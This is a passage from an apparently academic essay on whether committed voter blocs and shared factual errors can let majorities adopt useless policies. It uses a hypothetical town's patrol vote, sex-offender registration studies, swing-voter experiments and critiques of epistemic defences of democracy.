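Actual support is 45% among homeowners and 67% among renters, or 56% overall. If everyone were well informed, it would be 25% among homeowners and 15% among renters, or 20% overall. So m is 0.2, and the other 36 percentage points come from mistaken voters, who make up 45% of the conditional voters, as in the original town. Polling only the well-informed residents would give 22.5%, because three quarters of them are homeowners.

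Caplan uses similar reasoning to compare the public with economists, and some of the estimated differences are very large. With other traits held constant, 70% of the public thought that companies sending jobs overseas was a major problem for the economy, compared with 19% of economists. Education has a smaller but still substantial effect on some questions. For example, 69% of people with the least schooling said that having too many immigrants was a major problem, compared with 26% of those with the most.

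Knowledge may not cause all of these differences. People who already trust markets may be more likely to study economics, and no survey measures every trait that might affect both knowledge and opinions. General knowledge is also a poor guide to whether someone knows the specific fact that matters. A resident could name every member of the government and still believe that the patrols work.

The political scientist Martin Gilens dealt with both problems by giving a relevant fact to randomly chosen respondents and comparing their opinions with those of respondents who didn't receive it. Because the choice was random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so the fact probably caused any difference in their opinions. The result still depends on whether respondents believe the fact, and being told one fact in a survey is different from hearing both sides argue about it in a campaign.

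### A law with no detectable effect on reoffending

Sex-offender registration and notification in the United States is a real policy that may resemble the patrols. Registration requires people convicted of sexual offences to give their details to the police after release, which is meant to help the police find suspects and to deter reoffending. Notification tells the public who these people are and where they live, which is meant to help residents protect themselves.

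Fairfax-Columbo, Hamilton and colleagues (2025) argue that American sex-offender policies do not reduce reoffending and may even make it more likely, because they make it harder for the people subject to them to find the stable housing, work and social support that lower their risk.

These laws also began in circumstances that could make them look effective. Washington State introduced a modern version in 1990 after several widely reported sex crimes, and New Jersey passed Megan's Law in 1994 after the murder of a child, Megan Kanka. Sexual offences in New Jersey then fell steadily, but so did other crime.

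*The effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification* (Zgoba and Mitchell, 2021) combined 18 studies covering 474,640 people who had been in prison or jail. On average, the odds of reoffending were 3.8% lower under registration and notification laws. The 95% confidence interval, the range of average effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 31.5% lower to 35.1% higher.

If 100 of every 1,000 people would reoffend without the laws, these figures imply that about 97 would with them, though anything from 71 to 131 would be compatible with the data. That range is too wide to justify treating the effect as zero, although Zgoba and Mitchell conclude that the policies demonstrate no effect. Preventing 29 of those 100 people from reoffending would be a major benefit, and causing 31 more people to reoffend would be a serious harm. To show that voters are wrong to think the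 laws worthwhile, researchers would need an interval whose most favourable end is still below the smallest benefit that would justify the laws. They wouldn't have to prove that the effect is exactly zero.

Of the 18 individual studies, six found significantly less reoffending under the laws, five found significantly more, and seven found no significant difference. One found that the odds of reoffending were more than 25 times as high under the laws. A simple average of all 18 results on a logarithmic scale reproduces the 3.8% reduction. Without that one result, the average reduction is about 21%, which is not quite statistically significant.

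The results also depend on the statistical model. Zgoba and Mitchell's main model allows the laws' effects to differ between studies and, because the results vary so much, gives the studies similar weight. Their alternative model assumes the same true effect everywhere and gives the most weight to the most precise studies. It produces a significant 13.5% reduction in the odds of reoffending of any kind, but a significant 6.9% increase for sexual offences. The main model seems more suitable for such varied results, though it produces a wide interval.

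Registration and notification may also have different effects that partly offset each other. An article from the Cato Institute on 15 states reports that registration alone may reduce repeat offences against friends, acquaintances and neighbours, because it helps the police to supervise offenders. It also reports evidence against the idea that notification reduces reoffending, which makes notification a better candidate than registration for a policy with no effect. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Does Sex Offender Registration and Notification Reduce Crime?* (2009) found no significant effect of the laws on reoffending, but cautioned that it had found only seven credible studies.

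### Who would support the laws if they did not work

The laws are popular. *Sanctions for Sex Offenders* (Comartin, Kernsmith and Kernsmith, 2009), a telephone survey of 703 people in Michigan, found the strongest support for notification and for limits on where offenders may live. Many people also believe the registry works, according to the criminologist Socia's (2023) expert report for a court case.

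A 2007 Florida survey by Jill Levenson and colleagues came close to measuring committed support. Respondents said they would support sex offender policies even without scientific proof that the policies reduce sexual abuse, according to *Perceptions of and support for sex offender policies* (Koon-Magnin, 2015). A later thesis based on the same questionnaire, *Public Perceptions About Community Notification Policies*, reported a similar answer.

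If more than half of the electorate meant this literally, m would be above one half and the laws would have a majority without any mistaken voters. With m at 0.6, for instance, they would get 60% of the vote even if every conditional voter knew the laws were useless. False beliefs could still enlarge that majority.

However, the survey answer probably overstates m. A conditional voter who trusts common sense more than research could give the same answer, because a law may work even without evidence that it does. Suppose 70% of the electorate gave that answer. The table shows how the result changes with the fraction of them who would still support the laws if convinced that the laws did nothing.

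| Fraction of the 70% who are committed | m | Threshold for the mistaken share (e) |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.175 | 0.39 |
| One half | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Three quarters | 0.525 | none |

Socia also reports that much of the public admits that scientific evidence would not change its mind about whether the registry works. This is a different kind of resistance, because someone who refuses to give up a false belief may still be a conditional voter, and would then count towards e.

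When Koon-Magnin showed the evidence to two samples of Alabama residents, their support did not change. In *Must the Show Go On?*, Campbell and Newheiser (2019) ran three studies with 997 participants, measuring support for registration and residence restrictions before and after people read that these laws fail to reduce sex crimes. Average support fell by 0.69 standard deviations but remained positive.

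A fall of that size suggests that many people's support depends at least partly on whether the laws work. The fall may be somewhat exaggerated, because people who rate a law twice, with criticism of it in between, can easily guess what the researchers expect. The remaining support could come from committed supporters or from people who didn't believe the evidence. An average rating also doesn't show how many people still favoured the laws. To estimate m, researchers would have to count the participants who accepted that the laws don't work and would still vote for them.

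### Reasons that follow support

Some people may decide they like a policy and only then say it works. Socia and Harris (2016) suggest that myths about sex offenders may help produce laws that have symbolic value but fall short of their stated aim of protecting children. Someone who values a law because it publicly condemns abuse might still defend it as a way to prevent abuse, because that is its official purpose.

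Psychologists use the term "crime control theater" for laws that the public strongly supports even though research suggests they fail. In *The Public's Perception of Crime Control Theater Laws*, Krauss, Cook and colleagues asked a representative sample of 540 people about five such laws, including sex-offender registries, and five other laws. People thought the first five were more effective and supported them more, but the difference in support was larger than the difference in perceived effectiveness. Perceived effectiveness therefore doesn't seem to explain all of their popularity.

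*Changing the Public's Crime Control Theater Attitudes*, by Krauss, Cook and colleagues, reports a separate experiment with 217 participants that used videos designed to change people's views of sex-offender registries and housing restrictions. Videos that presented facts and videos that told a story both lowered support for the laws, but neither kind lowered ratings of their effectiveness. If people supported the laws only because they thought them effective, support should not have fallen without a fall in those ratings. The videos may have drawn attention to the laws' costs, which would fit the model, or they may have changed how people felt about them for other reasons.

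If people support a policy first and give reasons afterward, surveys will overstate e and understate m. Suppose 70 of a town's 100 residents support the patrols, and 60 of these say the patrols work. The other 10 supporters and all 30 opponents say they don't. If we take these answers at face value, 10 residents are committed and 60 of the other 90 are mistaken. But perhaps 40 of the 60 would support the patrols even if they thought the patrols didn't work, and only say they work because it sounds like a better reason. Then 50 residents are committed, and only 20 of the other 50 are mistaken conditional voters.

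| | Answers taken at face value | 40 supporters give reasons after the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Committed supporters (m) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Mistaken share (e) | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Support now | 70% | 70% |
| Support if everyone knew the patrols were useless | 10% | 50% |

A survey of only beliefs and voting intentions would produce the same answers in both cases. But correcting the error would eliminate the majority in one case and leave a tie in the other.

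Some people may not believe the reasons they give. Two experiments in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* offered participants small payments for correct answers and for admitting "don't know". The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions that usually divide the parties. Similar payments might reveal whether the 60 residents really think the patrols work. They wouldn't show whether that belief explains anyone's vote, because people can come to believe sincerely in a policy they already like. Testing whether it does requires changing the belief and nothing else, as Dal Bó and colleagues did when they showed students different sets of true figures. This is much harder with a law that people have supported for years.

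## Whether strategic voting, representatives or new information correct the result

Long-held beliefs are hard to change, but the patrols could lose the vote even if the false belief survives. Unsure residents might abstain and leave the decision to people who know more, or the town might hand it to a representative who studies the evidence. If neither happens, residents might still learn from experience.

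### Unsure voters who abstain or offset the committed bloc

A vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied or within one vote of a tie. Feddersen and Pesendorfer argue in *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1995) that a rational voter should therefore ask what would have to be true for the other votes to be that close.

In their example, everyone prefers the status quo if a reform would be expensive and the reform if it would be cheap. At least one voter knows the cost, and the others think there is a 90% chance that it is high. If all the uninformed voters back the status quo, one of them can affect the result only when someone else has voted for the reform. Only informed voters would do that, and only if the reform is cheap. So each uninformed voter would do better to vote for the reform, despite thinking it is probably a bad idea. But if all of them did so, each would do better to vote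 for the status quo. Abstaining solves the problem because it leaves the decision to the people who know the cost.

The "curse" is the risk of overturning the informed voters' choice. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that if an uninformed voter expects to do equally well by voting for either option, abstaining is strictly better, even when voting costs nothing. The informed voters all back the correct option, so the wrong option is more likely than the correct one to be one vote behind. An uninformed vote is therefore more likely to change the result in favor of the wrong option.

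Committed voters change this advice. If one option has more committed supporters than the other, some uninformed voters should vote against it to offset its lead, and the rest should abstain. In a large electorate, the fraction of uninformed voters who should vote this way is

lead in committed votes / number of uninformed conditional voters

Suppose that 44 of the town's 80 conditional voters know the patrols are useless, and that the other 36 realise they don't know, instead of wrongly believing the patrols work. The patrols have a lead of 20 committed votes, so 20 of the 36 vote against them to offset this, and 16 abstain. The patrols lose 64 to 20. If all 36 abstained, they would lose 44 to 20.

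Offsetting matters more when few people are informed. If only 4 of the 80 knew whether the patrols worked and the other 76 abstained, ineffective patrols would win by 20 to 4. If 20 of the 76 instead voted against the patrols, their votes would offset the 20 in favor, and the 4 informed voters would decide the result. The patrols would then lose by 24 to 20 if they had no effect and win by 24 to 20 if they worked. If all 76 voted against the patrols, the town would reject them even if they worked.

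Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that a large electorate of strategic voters almost always makes the choice it would make if everyone were informed. This is a stronger defence of majority rule than the miracle of aggregation, because it holds even when a bloc of voters is committed to one side and uninformed voters don't split evenly.

Real voters abstain selectively. In Illinois in 1994, about 3.1 million people voted for governor but only 2.1 million voted on a constitutional amendment, although the amendment came first on the ballot. Some of the roughly one million who skipped the amendment may have been leaving the decision to others, but they may also not have been interested in it.

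### A laboratory test

Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with 56 Princeton students. Groups of seven had to guess which of two jars a die roll had selected. Both jars held six white balls, and one also held two red balls while the other held two yellow ones. Each student saw one ball from the selected jar. A red or yellow ball identified the jar, while a white ball revealed nothing.

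The students could vote for either jar or abstain. Each earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong. In some rounds, a computer added two or four votes for the red jar regardless of which jar was correct. The table shows how students voted after seeing a white ball.

| Chance that the red jar was correct | Computer votes for red | Voted red | Voted yellow | Abstained | Predicted to vote yellow |
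|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | under 1% | 8% | 91% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 6% | 43% | 51% | 36% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 4% | 77% | 19% | 76% |
| 5/9 | 0 | 20% | 7% | 73% | 0% |
| 5/9 | 2 | 6% | 30% | 63% | 33% |
| 5/9 | 4 | 4% | 58% | 38% | 73% |

Students who saw a coloured ball always voted for the correct jar. Most of the others abstained when the computer didn't vote, but they voted for yellow more often as the computer cast more votes for red. A simple reluctance to vote when unsure can't explain this, because a white ball was equally uninformative in every round.

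The students offset fewer of the computer's four votes when they had a slight reason to agree with it. On average, a little over five of the seven students saw a white ball. At even odds, their votes for yellow, minus their few votes for red, offset about 3.8 of the computer's votes. When the red jar had a 5/9 chance of being correct, they offset only about 2.9, although the theory predicts 3.8. The comparison is rough because different students took part in the two versions. Still, the town's mistaken voters think they have a much stronger reason to side with the bloc than a 5/9 chance.

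Larger groups also do worse than the theory predicts. *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections*, which reports a later experiment, found that uninformed voters again offset committed votes, but that decisions worsened more than predicted as the lead in committed votes grew.

### Mistaken voters who feel informed

A student who saw a white ball knew that they had learned nothing from it. The 36 mistaken voters in the town are more like students who saw a white ball and remember it as red. They think they are informed, and under the theory, informed people should vote.

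If 13 of the 36 mistaken voters were unsure enough to abstain, the patrols would lose 44 to 43. But doubt helps only if it is more common among the mistaken voters than among the correct ones. If half of each group abstained, 18 mistaken and 22 correct voters would remain, and the patrols' share of the vote would rise from 56% to 63%, because all 20 committed supporters would still vote.

*Aggregating Information by Voting* extends the swing voter's curse to people who all have some evidence, of varying quality. Many of them should still ignore their own evidence and abstain, because the other voters are more likely to back the better policy than the worse one. A shared bias can make that assumption false. In that case, a resident who abstains because they trust their neighbours' judgment would leave the decision to voters who are about to choose wrongly.

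Kartal and Tyran, in *Fake News, Voter Overconfidence, and the Quality of Democratic Choice*, analyse voters whose information may be wrong more often than right. They prove that if all voters use the same strategy, the best one is to vote with their information when it is accurate enough, vote against it when it is misleading enough, and abstain when it is in between.

For example, suppose 24 of the town's conditional voters have information that is right 90% of the time. The other 56 rely on false news and are right only 40% of the time. On average, 21.6 of the 24 and 22.4 of the 56 favour the correct option, which adds up to the original 44. The table shows how the result depends on what the 56 do.

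| What the 56 poorly informed voters do | Average votes for the patrols | Average votes against |
|---|---|---|
| Vote with their information | 56 | 44 |
| Abstain | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Vote against their information | 44.8 | 55.2 |

Abstention alone isn't quite enough, because the committed supporters almost cancel out the well-informed voters. The best of the three choices requires the 56 to know that their information is usually wrong. If they think it is right 70% of the time, they will vote with it and the patrols will win. If it really were right that often, voting with it would defeat the patrols by about 61 to 39. The harm therefore depends on both the false news and people's trust in it.

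People seem reluctant to reverse their judgments even when they have good reason to. In Morton and colleagues' quiz, few students switched after learning that most earlier voters had been wrong.

### When caution defeats a good policy

Voters who reason carefully about one another can also reject a policy that most of them would want. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2023), in *The Perverse Politics of Polarization*, imagine three voters, Ann, Bella and Carol, who must choose between a new policy and one worth nothing to anyone. The new policy would benefit two of them by 2 each and cost the third 3, but nobody knows who would lose. Each expects to gain

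2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = 1/3

so if they knew that nobody had any further information, all three would vote for it.

Now suppose that each voter has a small chance of privately learning how the policy would affect her, and that everyone expects uninformed voters to oppose it. Ann's vote matters only if Bella and Carol disagree. In that case, one of them has voted for the policy, and she must have learned that she would gain. Only one other person can gain, so Ann's own chance falls from two thirds to about one half, and her expected result becomes

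1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 3 = −1/2

She votes against the policy. Bella and Carol reason the same way, and the policy almost certainly fails even though probably none of them has learned anything.

This outcome isn't inevitable, because the policy passes if everyone expects uninformed voters to support it. The problem arises only when good news for one person is bad news for another. Ali and colleagues find that if a policy helps or harms everybody alike, voters almost always choose the option that looked better at the outset. Useless patrols harm all the conditional voters alike, so this kind of suspicion gives them no reason to ignore the swing voter's curse. But if a useful scheme protected some streets at the expense of others, suspicion of its supporters could defeat it.

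### Choosing representatives and informing them

The town could also elect someone to decide about the patrols. The closest economic analysis, David Romer's *Misconceptions and Political Outcomes* (1997), found that if people's errors about the effects of policies are correlated, democracies can make bad decisions even when everyone wants the same thing. In the support formula, this is the case where m is zero and more than half of the voters must be mistaken.

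Romer (2003) concludes that, under plausible assumptions, choosing candidates from among the best-informed people doesn't solve the problem. Subsidising information helps, as does giving representatives information after they are elected.

The town illustrates one possible reason for this difference. Suppose that 100 experts are willing to stand for office and 95 of them know that the patrols are useless. If one of the other five promises to keep the patrols and residents vote on that issue alone, that candidate beats any opponent by 56 to 44. Residents judge the candidates by the same false belief they would use to judge the policy, so they elect an expert who shares it. The result would be the same if 99 of the experts knew that the patrols were useless.

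New representatives can be briefed on the evidence after voters have chosen them. If they accept it 60% of the time and are free to act on it, the town will drop the patrols 60% of the time instead of never. The briefing can change the result only if the representative cares whether the patrols reduce burglary, which a committed supporter does not. A representative who wants another term also has to consider the 56 residents who still want the patrols.

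Subsidised information acts earlier, by reducing the share of voters who are mistaken, so it can improve their choice of both policies and candidates. But Ali and colleagues cite work by Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita arguing that making voters more competent may leave them worse off, because it also changes how politicians behave.

Romer finds that concentrating power has ambiguous effects, and in the town it could make error either less or more likely. A randomly chosen resident would support the useless patrols 56% of the time, while a large electorate with the same proportions would almost always adopt them. If only 20% of conditional voters were mistaken, a large electorate would almost never adopt the patrols, but a random resident would still support them 36% of the time.

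### What Brazilian mayors did with research

Officials sometimes act on evidence. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, studied 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a national convention. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Such letters had worked in several randomised trials. About 38% of the invited mayors attended.

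When Hjort and colleagues surveyed the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32% of the uninvited group were using reminders. Attending the session raised the probability of using them by an estimated 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval from about zero to 21). Because most invited mayors did not attend, the invitation itself raised use by only about 4 points.

The session also gave mayors and their finance staff more accurate beliefs about the letters. This suggests that the research mattered, although some mayors may have adopted the letters simply because they heard about them at the session.

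The reminder letters the mayors adopted are an easy case because they are cheap, effective and not obviously controversial. The town's representative would face a harder one, having to abandon an ineffective policy against the wishes of most voters.

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials to estimate the effect of early childhood programmes, then showed many of them the result of a study. On average, officials moved about a third of the way from their own estimate towards the study's result, though about a quarter didn't change their estimates. Officials responded to disappointing results about as strongly as to encouraging ones. The experiment measured beliefs only minutes after officials saw the evidence, and nobody had to end a programme.

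### Why failure may not end the error

Voters can keep a mistaken view of what causes crime even after governments that act on it repeatedly fail. Levy, Razin and Young, in *Misspecified Politics and the Recurrence of Populism*, model two groups of voters who want the same outcome. "Complex" voters consider every policy that affects it, while "simple" voters ignore some. Both groups learn from past policies and their results. The group that thinks it has more to gain from governing wins the election, because its members are more willing to vote.

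For example, suppose that policing reduces crime by 3 points per unit of effort and youth work by 4, but simple voters think that only policing matters. Resources are limited, so the squares of the two efforts can't add up to more than 1. A complex government does best with 0.6 units of policing and 0.8 of youth work, which reduce crime by 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 points. A simple government puts everything into policing and reduces crime by 3 points.

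In the long run, the simple voters in this example believe that policing has an effect of 5 per unit instead of 3. The table compares what they expect with what happens.

| Government | Policing | Youth work | Reduction that simple voters expect | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 |
| Simple | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

When the complex group governs, crime falls by more than the simple voters expected. They credit policing with the effects of youth work and conclude that more policing would reduce crime further. When they take power and act on this belief, the results disappoint them, their confidence falls, and they lose office. Their confidence recovers under the next complex government. With these numbers, the simple voters govern about 37.5% of the time.

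But policing does reduce crime in this example. Levy and colleagues also show that if a policy has no effect, both groups' beliefs converge on the truth, because governments never carry out a policy in exactly the same way twice and voters can learn from the small variations. Their model explains why people might go on overrating a policy that works a little, but not why they would go on believing in useless patrols.

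That is a real objection to the idea that a useless policy could keep its majority forever, but it assumes that voters analyse a long record correctly. In the earlier example of a town that hires patrols whenever crime spikes, residents who compared all the years with patrols to all the years without them would eventually discover that the patrols do nothing, while those who compared only the years just before and after each hiring would become more convinced that the patrols work. The students who learned from repeated votes in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment had a much easier task, because they saw their payoffs after every round.

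### How far the error has to fall

A majority can reject the patrols even if most mistaken voters remain mistaken. In the town of 100, correcting 6 of the 36 mistaken voters produces a tie, and correcting a seventh defeats the patrols.

In general, the fraction of mistaken voters who must learn the truth to produce a tie is

(S − 1/2) / (S − m)

where S is the policy's share of the vote and m is the share of committed supporters. The table gives this fraction when 45% of conditional voters are mistaken.

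| Committed supporters (m) | Support for the policy (S) | Fraction of mistaken voters to correct for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.5% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 61.5% | 37% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 72.5% | 100% |

Correcting a sixth of the mistaken voters may still take a lot of persuasion. Suppose the conditional voters' estimates of the patrols' value average £14 with a standard deviation of £50, as in the earlier example of a misleading crime statistic. A reliable study moves everyone a third of the way towards the true value of zero, about as far as studies moved the Brazilian officials. Someone who valued the patrols at £30 now values them at £20, so only people who started above £30 still think the patrols are worth more than their £20 cost. About 37.5% of conditional voters, or 30 people, started above £30, and their votes for the patrols are just enough for a tie.

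A correction also has to outpace new mistakes. Suppose that each year a fraction d of the correct conditional voters become mistaken, perhaps because crime has fallen again after a spike, while a fraction c of the mistaken ones learn the truth. The mistaken share eventually settles at

d / (c + d)

With a fifth of the electorate committed, the mistaken share settles below the threshold of 37.5% only if c, the fraction of mistaken voters who learn the truth each year, is more than five thirds of d, the fraction of correct voters who are misled each year. If d is 15%, c has to be more than 25%. If c were 18%, the mistaken share would settle at about 45%, and the patrols would keep their majority.

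## What the model means for the epistemic defence of majority rule

If useless patrols can keep their majority year after year, majorities may be worse judges than the epistemic defences of majority rule assume. The argument against those defences has five premises:

1. The defence requires voters' average competence to be above one half on the question at hand.
2. Committed supporters of a useless policy have a competence of zero, and shared errors lower the competence of everyone else. Together they bring the average below one half if the mistaken share exceeds (1/2 − m) / (1 − m).
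3. If average competence is below one half and votes are independent given the question, a large electorate almost certainly chooses wrongly.
4. On some real questions, the mistaken share exceeds that threshold.
5. These questions are common and important enough to make majorities less reliable than the alternatives.

If all five premises are true, the epistemic defence fails. The first is an interpretation of what the defence claims, and it fits the jury theorem better than it fits some other defences. The second and third are mathematical, and the last two are empirical. It is plausible that mistaken voters and a committed bloc sometimes carry a useless policy, but the surveys do not measure the size of both groups for a policy that certainly has no effect.

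Without the fifth premise, the argument shows only that majorities sometimes go wrong, which no defender denies. In the earlier example of a town that votes on many useless policies, misleading news causes a large electorate to choose wrongly on 30% of them, compared with 44% for a randomly chosen resident and 50% for a coin flip.

### Two premises that cannot be justified together

The phrase "on the question at hand" matters because people often defend the jury theorem by appealing to voters' record over many questions. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that the theorem looks well supported only because its defenders switch between considering a single question and considering many.

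Suppose we hold fixed everything that could influence more than one voter on a single question, such as the crime figures, the newspapers and the public debate. Only private matters can then vary, such as how well someone slept, so we can reasonably treat the votes as independent. But we can't know that the voters' competence is above one half without knowing whether the shared evidence is misleading, which requires knowing the right answer. Dietrich gives the example of an innocent defendant who cries out "I am guilty" to protect the murderer. An onlooker can see that the jurors will probably convict, and can infer that their competence is close to one or zero, but can't tell which.

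The same problem arises with the vote on the patrols. Because 56% of residents voted for them, average competence is 0.56 if the patrols are worth having and 0.44 if they aren't, and an onlooker can't tell which from the count alone.

Suppose instead that the question is drawn at random from all those the town will ever vote on. Competence above one half becomes plausible, because misleading questions are presumably a minority. But the shared evidence varies from question to question, so the votes are no longer independent.

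In the town where the news is misleading on 30% of questions, residents vote correctly 55.6% of the time on average. A majority of 1,001 residents would be right about 70% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% if their votes were independent.

Dietrich points out that anyone who defends majority rule as an institution has to consider all the questions people will use it to decide. The independence premise then fails. He still finds it plausible that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, but he thinks it is usually plausible that very large groups are almost certain to be correct only if a "correct" decision means one that the available information justifies. By that standard, a vote for the patrols could be correct if all the published figures made them look effective, even though residents would be paying £20 for patrols that have no effect.

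The same reasoning applies to the critics, who can't show that competence is below one half on a particular question without evidence about the right answer that is independent of the vote.

### What the miracle of aggregation requires

The miracle of aggregation needs the errors of uninformed voters to balance and the committed blocs to cancel. We can combine these two conditions. Let k be the share of voters who know that the policy is useless and vote against it, let u be the share who are guessing, and let q be the fraction of guessers who choose the policy. As before, m and o are the shares of committed supporters and opponents. The useless policy loses only if

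k > (m − o) + u(2q − 1)

The first term on the right is the committed supporters' lead over the committed opponents, and the second is the lead the policy gets from guesses. The informed voters have to outnumber the two leads combined.

In Caplan's version, 1% of voters are informed, 99% guess and nobody is committed. If 50.6% of the guessers choose the useless policy, their votes give it a lead of about 1.2% of the electorate, which is enough to outweigh the informed 1%. An informed group of 10% can offset only a somewhat larger bias. If another 5% of voters are committed supporters and the remaining 85% guess, the policy wins once the guesses favour it by 53 to 47.

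Such small imbalances are hard to rule out. The people Elmendorf and colleagues surveyed seemed to be doing little more than guessing about housing supply, yet their answers didn't split evenly. The miracle of aggregation therefore gives little support to majority rule unless there is a separate reason to think that guesses balance out on the question at hand.

### Cognitive diversity

A third defence relies on differences in how people think, and doesn't need independent votes or enormous numbers. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, Landemore (2012) argues that groups decide well when their members interpret problems differently and use different methods to predict what will happen. Including more people tends to bring in more of these differences, so she expects democracies to decide better than small elites.

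Landemore draws on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page. If one person judges a candidate by social policy and another by economic policy, one is more likely to be right when the other is wrong, so their mistakes tend to offset each other. For numerical estimates, the benefit of diversity is exact:

(error of the group's average)² = average squared error of individuals − variance of their estimates

Suppose the conditional voters' estimates of what the patrols are worth average £14, with a standard deviation of £50. The true value is zero, so the average squared error is 14² + 50², or 2,696. Subtracting the variance of 2,500 leaves 196, the squared error of the group's average. That average is wrong by £14, while a typical individual is wrong by about £52. The average also gives the right verdict, since it puts the patrols' value below their £20 cost.

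But the town votes instead of averaging estimates. With a fifth of the electorate committed, the patrols win with 56%. If the average stayed at £14 but the standard deviation fell to £15, about 34% of conditional voters would think the patrols worth the cost, and the patrols would lose with 48%. So diversity of opinion can help a useless policy win when a committed bloc needs only a minority of the other voters. The objection is limited because a wide spread of estimates isn't quite what Landemore means by diversity, and different ways of thinking might also bring the average closer to the truth.

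Landemore accepts that her argument is as vulnerable to systematic bias as the jury theorem. If citizens share enough wrong views, majority rule will amplify them, and a randomly chosen citizen might decide better. She thinks this is unlikely because it requires people to be both inaccurate and alike in how they make predictions, and a free society encourages dissent. This is a reasonable reply to the worst case, but the patrols win a majority in a much milder case, where most of the conditional voters are right and their estimates differ widely. Landemore also notes that people can use only so many different considerations, so members of a very large electorate will often rely on the same ones. The town is an example of this, since most people there look at the crime index.

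The political philosopher Jason Brennan argues that systematic error defeats the jury theorem, the miracle of aggregation and the case from diversity. In a passage quoted by the blogger Kling, he holds that citizens share "the same incorrect model of the world". His argument is sound if he is right about citizens, but it does not need so strong a claim. In Kendall and Charles's experiment, more people gave correct advice than favoured either colour, and the mistakes still leaned towards blue. Such a lean can be enough to produce a majority for a policy that has no effect when a bloc of voters adds to it.

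*Analytical Democratic Theory* (Farrell, Mercier and Schwartzberg, 2022) replies that Brennan and other sceptics rely on outdated psychology. It cites research in which good arguments usually changed people's minds at least partly, and corrections rarely strengthened their belief in a falsehood. Sceptics often mention Solomon Asch's experiments, in which some people agreed with a group's obviously wrong answers, but almost nobody did so when they could answer privately, as voters do. The paper also argues that defenders of democracy are too optimistic, and it recommends studying which kinds of groups correct their members' biases. The patrol vote supports that recommendation, since the same residents can reject the patrols or adopt them depending on who else takes part.

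### Discussion before the vote

Landemore's argument is stronger for discussion than for voting, because discussion can weed out bad reasons, while a vote counts whatever people believe when they cast it. Her example is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror's doubts start a discussion that leads the whole jury to acquit.

If the 44 residents who know the patrols are useless explained why, they would need to persuade only 7 of the 36 who disagree. But Brown notes in *Propaganda, Misinformation, and the Epistemic Value of Democracy* that Hong and Page's result on group problem-solving requires people to recognise the best solution once somebody proposes it. People who hold a false belief may not recognise it. Brown argues that false beliefs are worse than ignorance here, because someone who knows they know little about an issue can base their vote on something else.

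In one study that Brown describes, Americans were asked what share of families received welfare. Of those who correctly said about 7%, 47% were very or fairly confident in their answer, compared with 74% of those who said 25%. Brown also points out that studies of organised deliberation mostly measure how much people learn, not whether they give up false beliefs. In an Australian example, the share who knew a particular fact about a proposed republic rose from 16% to 73%, but many of those people may have had no earlier belief to abandon.

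Discussion could also make the error worse. Siscoe argues in *Epistemic Democracy and the Truth Connection* that giving citizens better reasons for their beliefs doesn't necessarily make those beliefs truer. If residents of several towns that hired patrols after crime spikes compared figures, they would have more evidence, all of it accurate, for the same wrong conclusion, unless somebody asked about towns without patrols.

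### Doing better than a coin

Estlund (2009) requires much less than near-certainty. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* argues that democratic decisions have authority if the procedure does better than chance and is the most reliable of the procedures that all "qualified" points of view can accept. A point of view is qualified if its objections carry moral weight, which excludes views such as the belief that one race has a right to rule the others. Estlund compares democratic decisions to jury verdicts. A jailer may not release a prisoner merely because he thinks the jury made a mistake, but the verdict wouldn't bind him if trials didn't tend to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent.

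On Estlund's view, residents may have a duty to pay for the patrols even though the patrols have no effect. A single wrong decision is no objection to this view, and Estlund himself rejects the jury theorem, partly because a systematic prejudice can easily make people less reliable than a coin flip. To challenge his view, the model would have to show that majorities generally do no better than chance.

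That is possible but difficult. In one of the earlier examples, a large electorate with a committed bloc adopted half of the useless policies put to it, which is no better than chance. But suppose the town also votes on useful policies, and the other residents are mistaken about them equally often. The same fifth of residents supports all of these policies too, and is now correct. Even when 55% of the other residents wrongly think that a useful policy doesn't work, the policy gets 20 of every 100 votes from the bloc and 36 from everyone else, and passes with 56%. If half of the proposals are useful, the town is right 75% of the time.

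The town would do no better than a coin toss on both kinds of question only if blocs supported the useless policies and opposed the useful ones. This could happen where a few people profit from waste and would lose from reform. How often it happens is an empirical question.

Estlund also says that an electorate of mostly selfish and uninformed voters would lack the reliability his theory requires. If real voters fall short, he would not lower the standard, because they may be failing to do something they could do. Their decisions would then have less authority than they appear to have.

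### Reasons for optimism

Goodin and Spiekermann defend a more ambitious view. In their 2018 book, as Williams (2025) describes it in *Does this democracy work?*, they argue that majority rule pools people's judgments well if voters are competent, independent and sincere enough, and that democracy can then outperform rule by experts. They can treat failures as cases where one of these conditions was not met. For example, they argue that campaign lies may have led voters to the wrong choice in the 2016 referendum on British membership of the European Union.

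One reason for optimism about majority rule is that a large electorate can reliably choose correctly even if each voter is only slightly more likely than not to be right. A committed bloc, such as the town's 20 committed supporters, removes much of that advantage. Optimism therefore requires either voters whose accuracy is well above the minimum or blocs that roughly cancel out.

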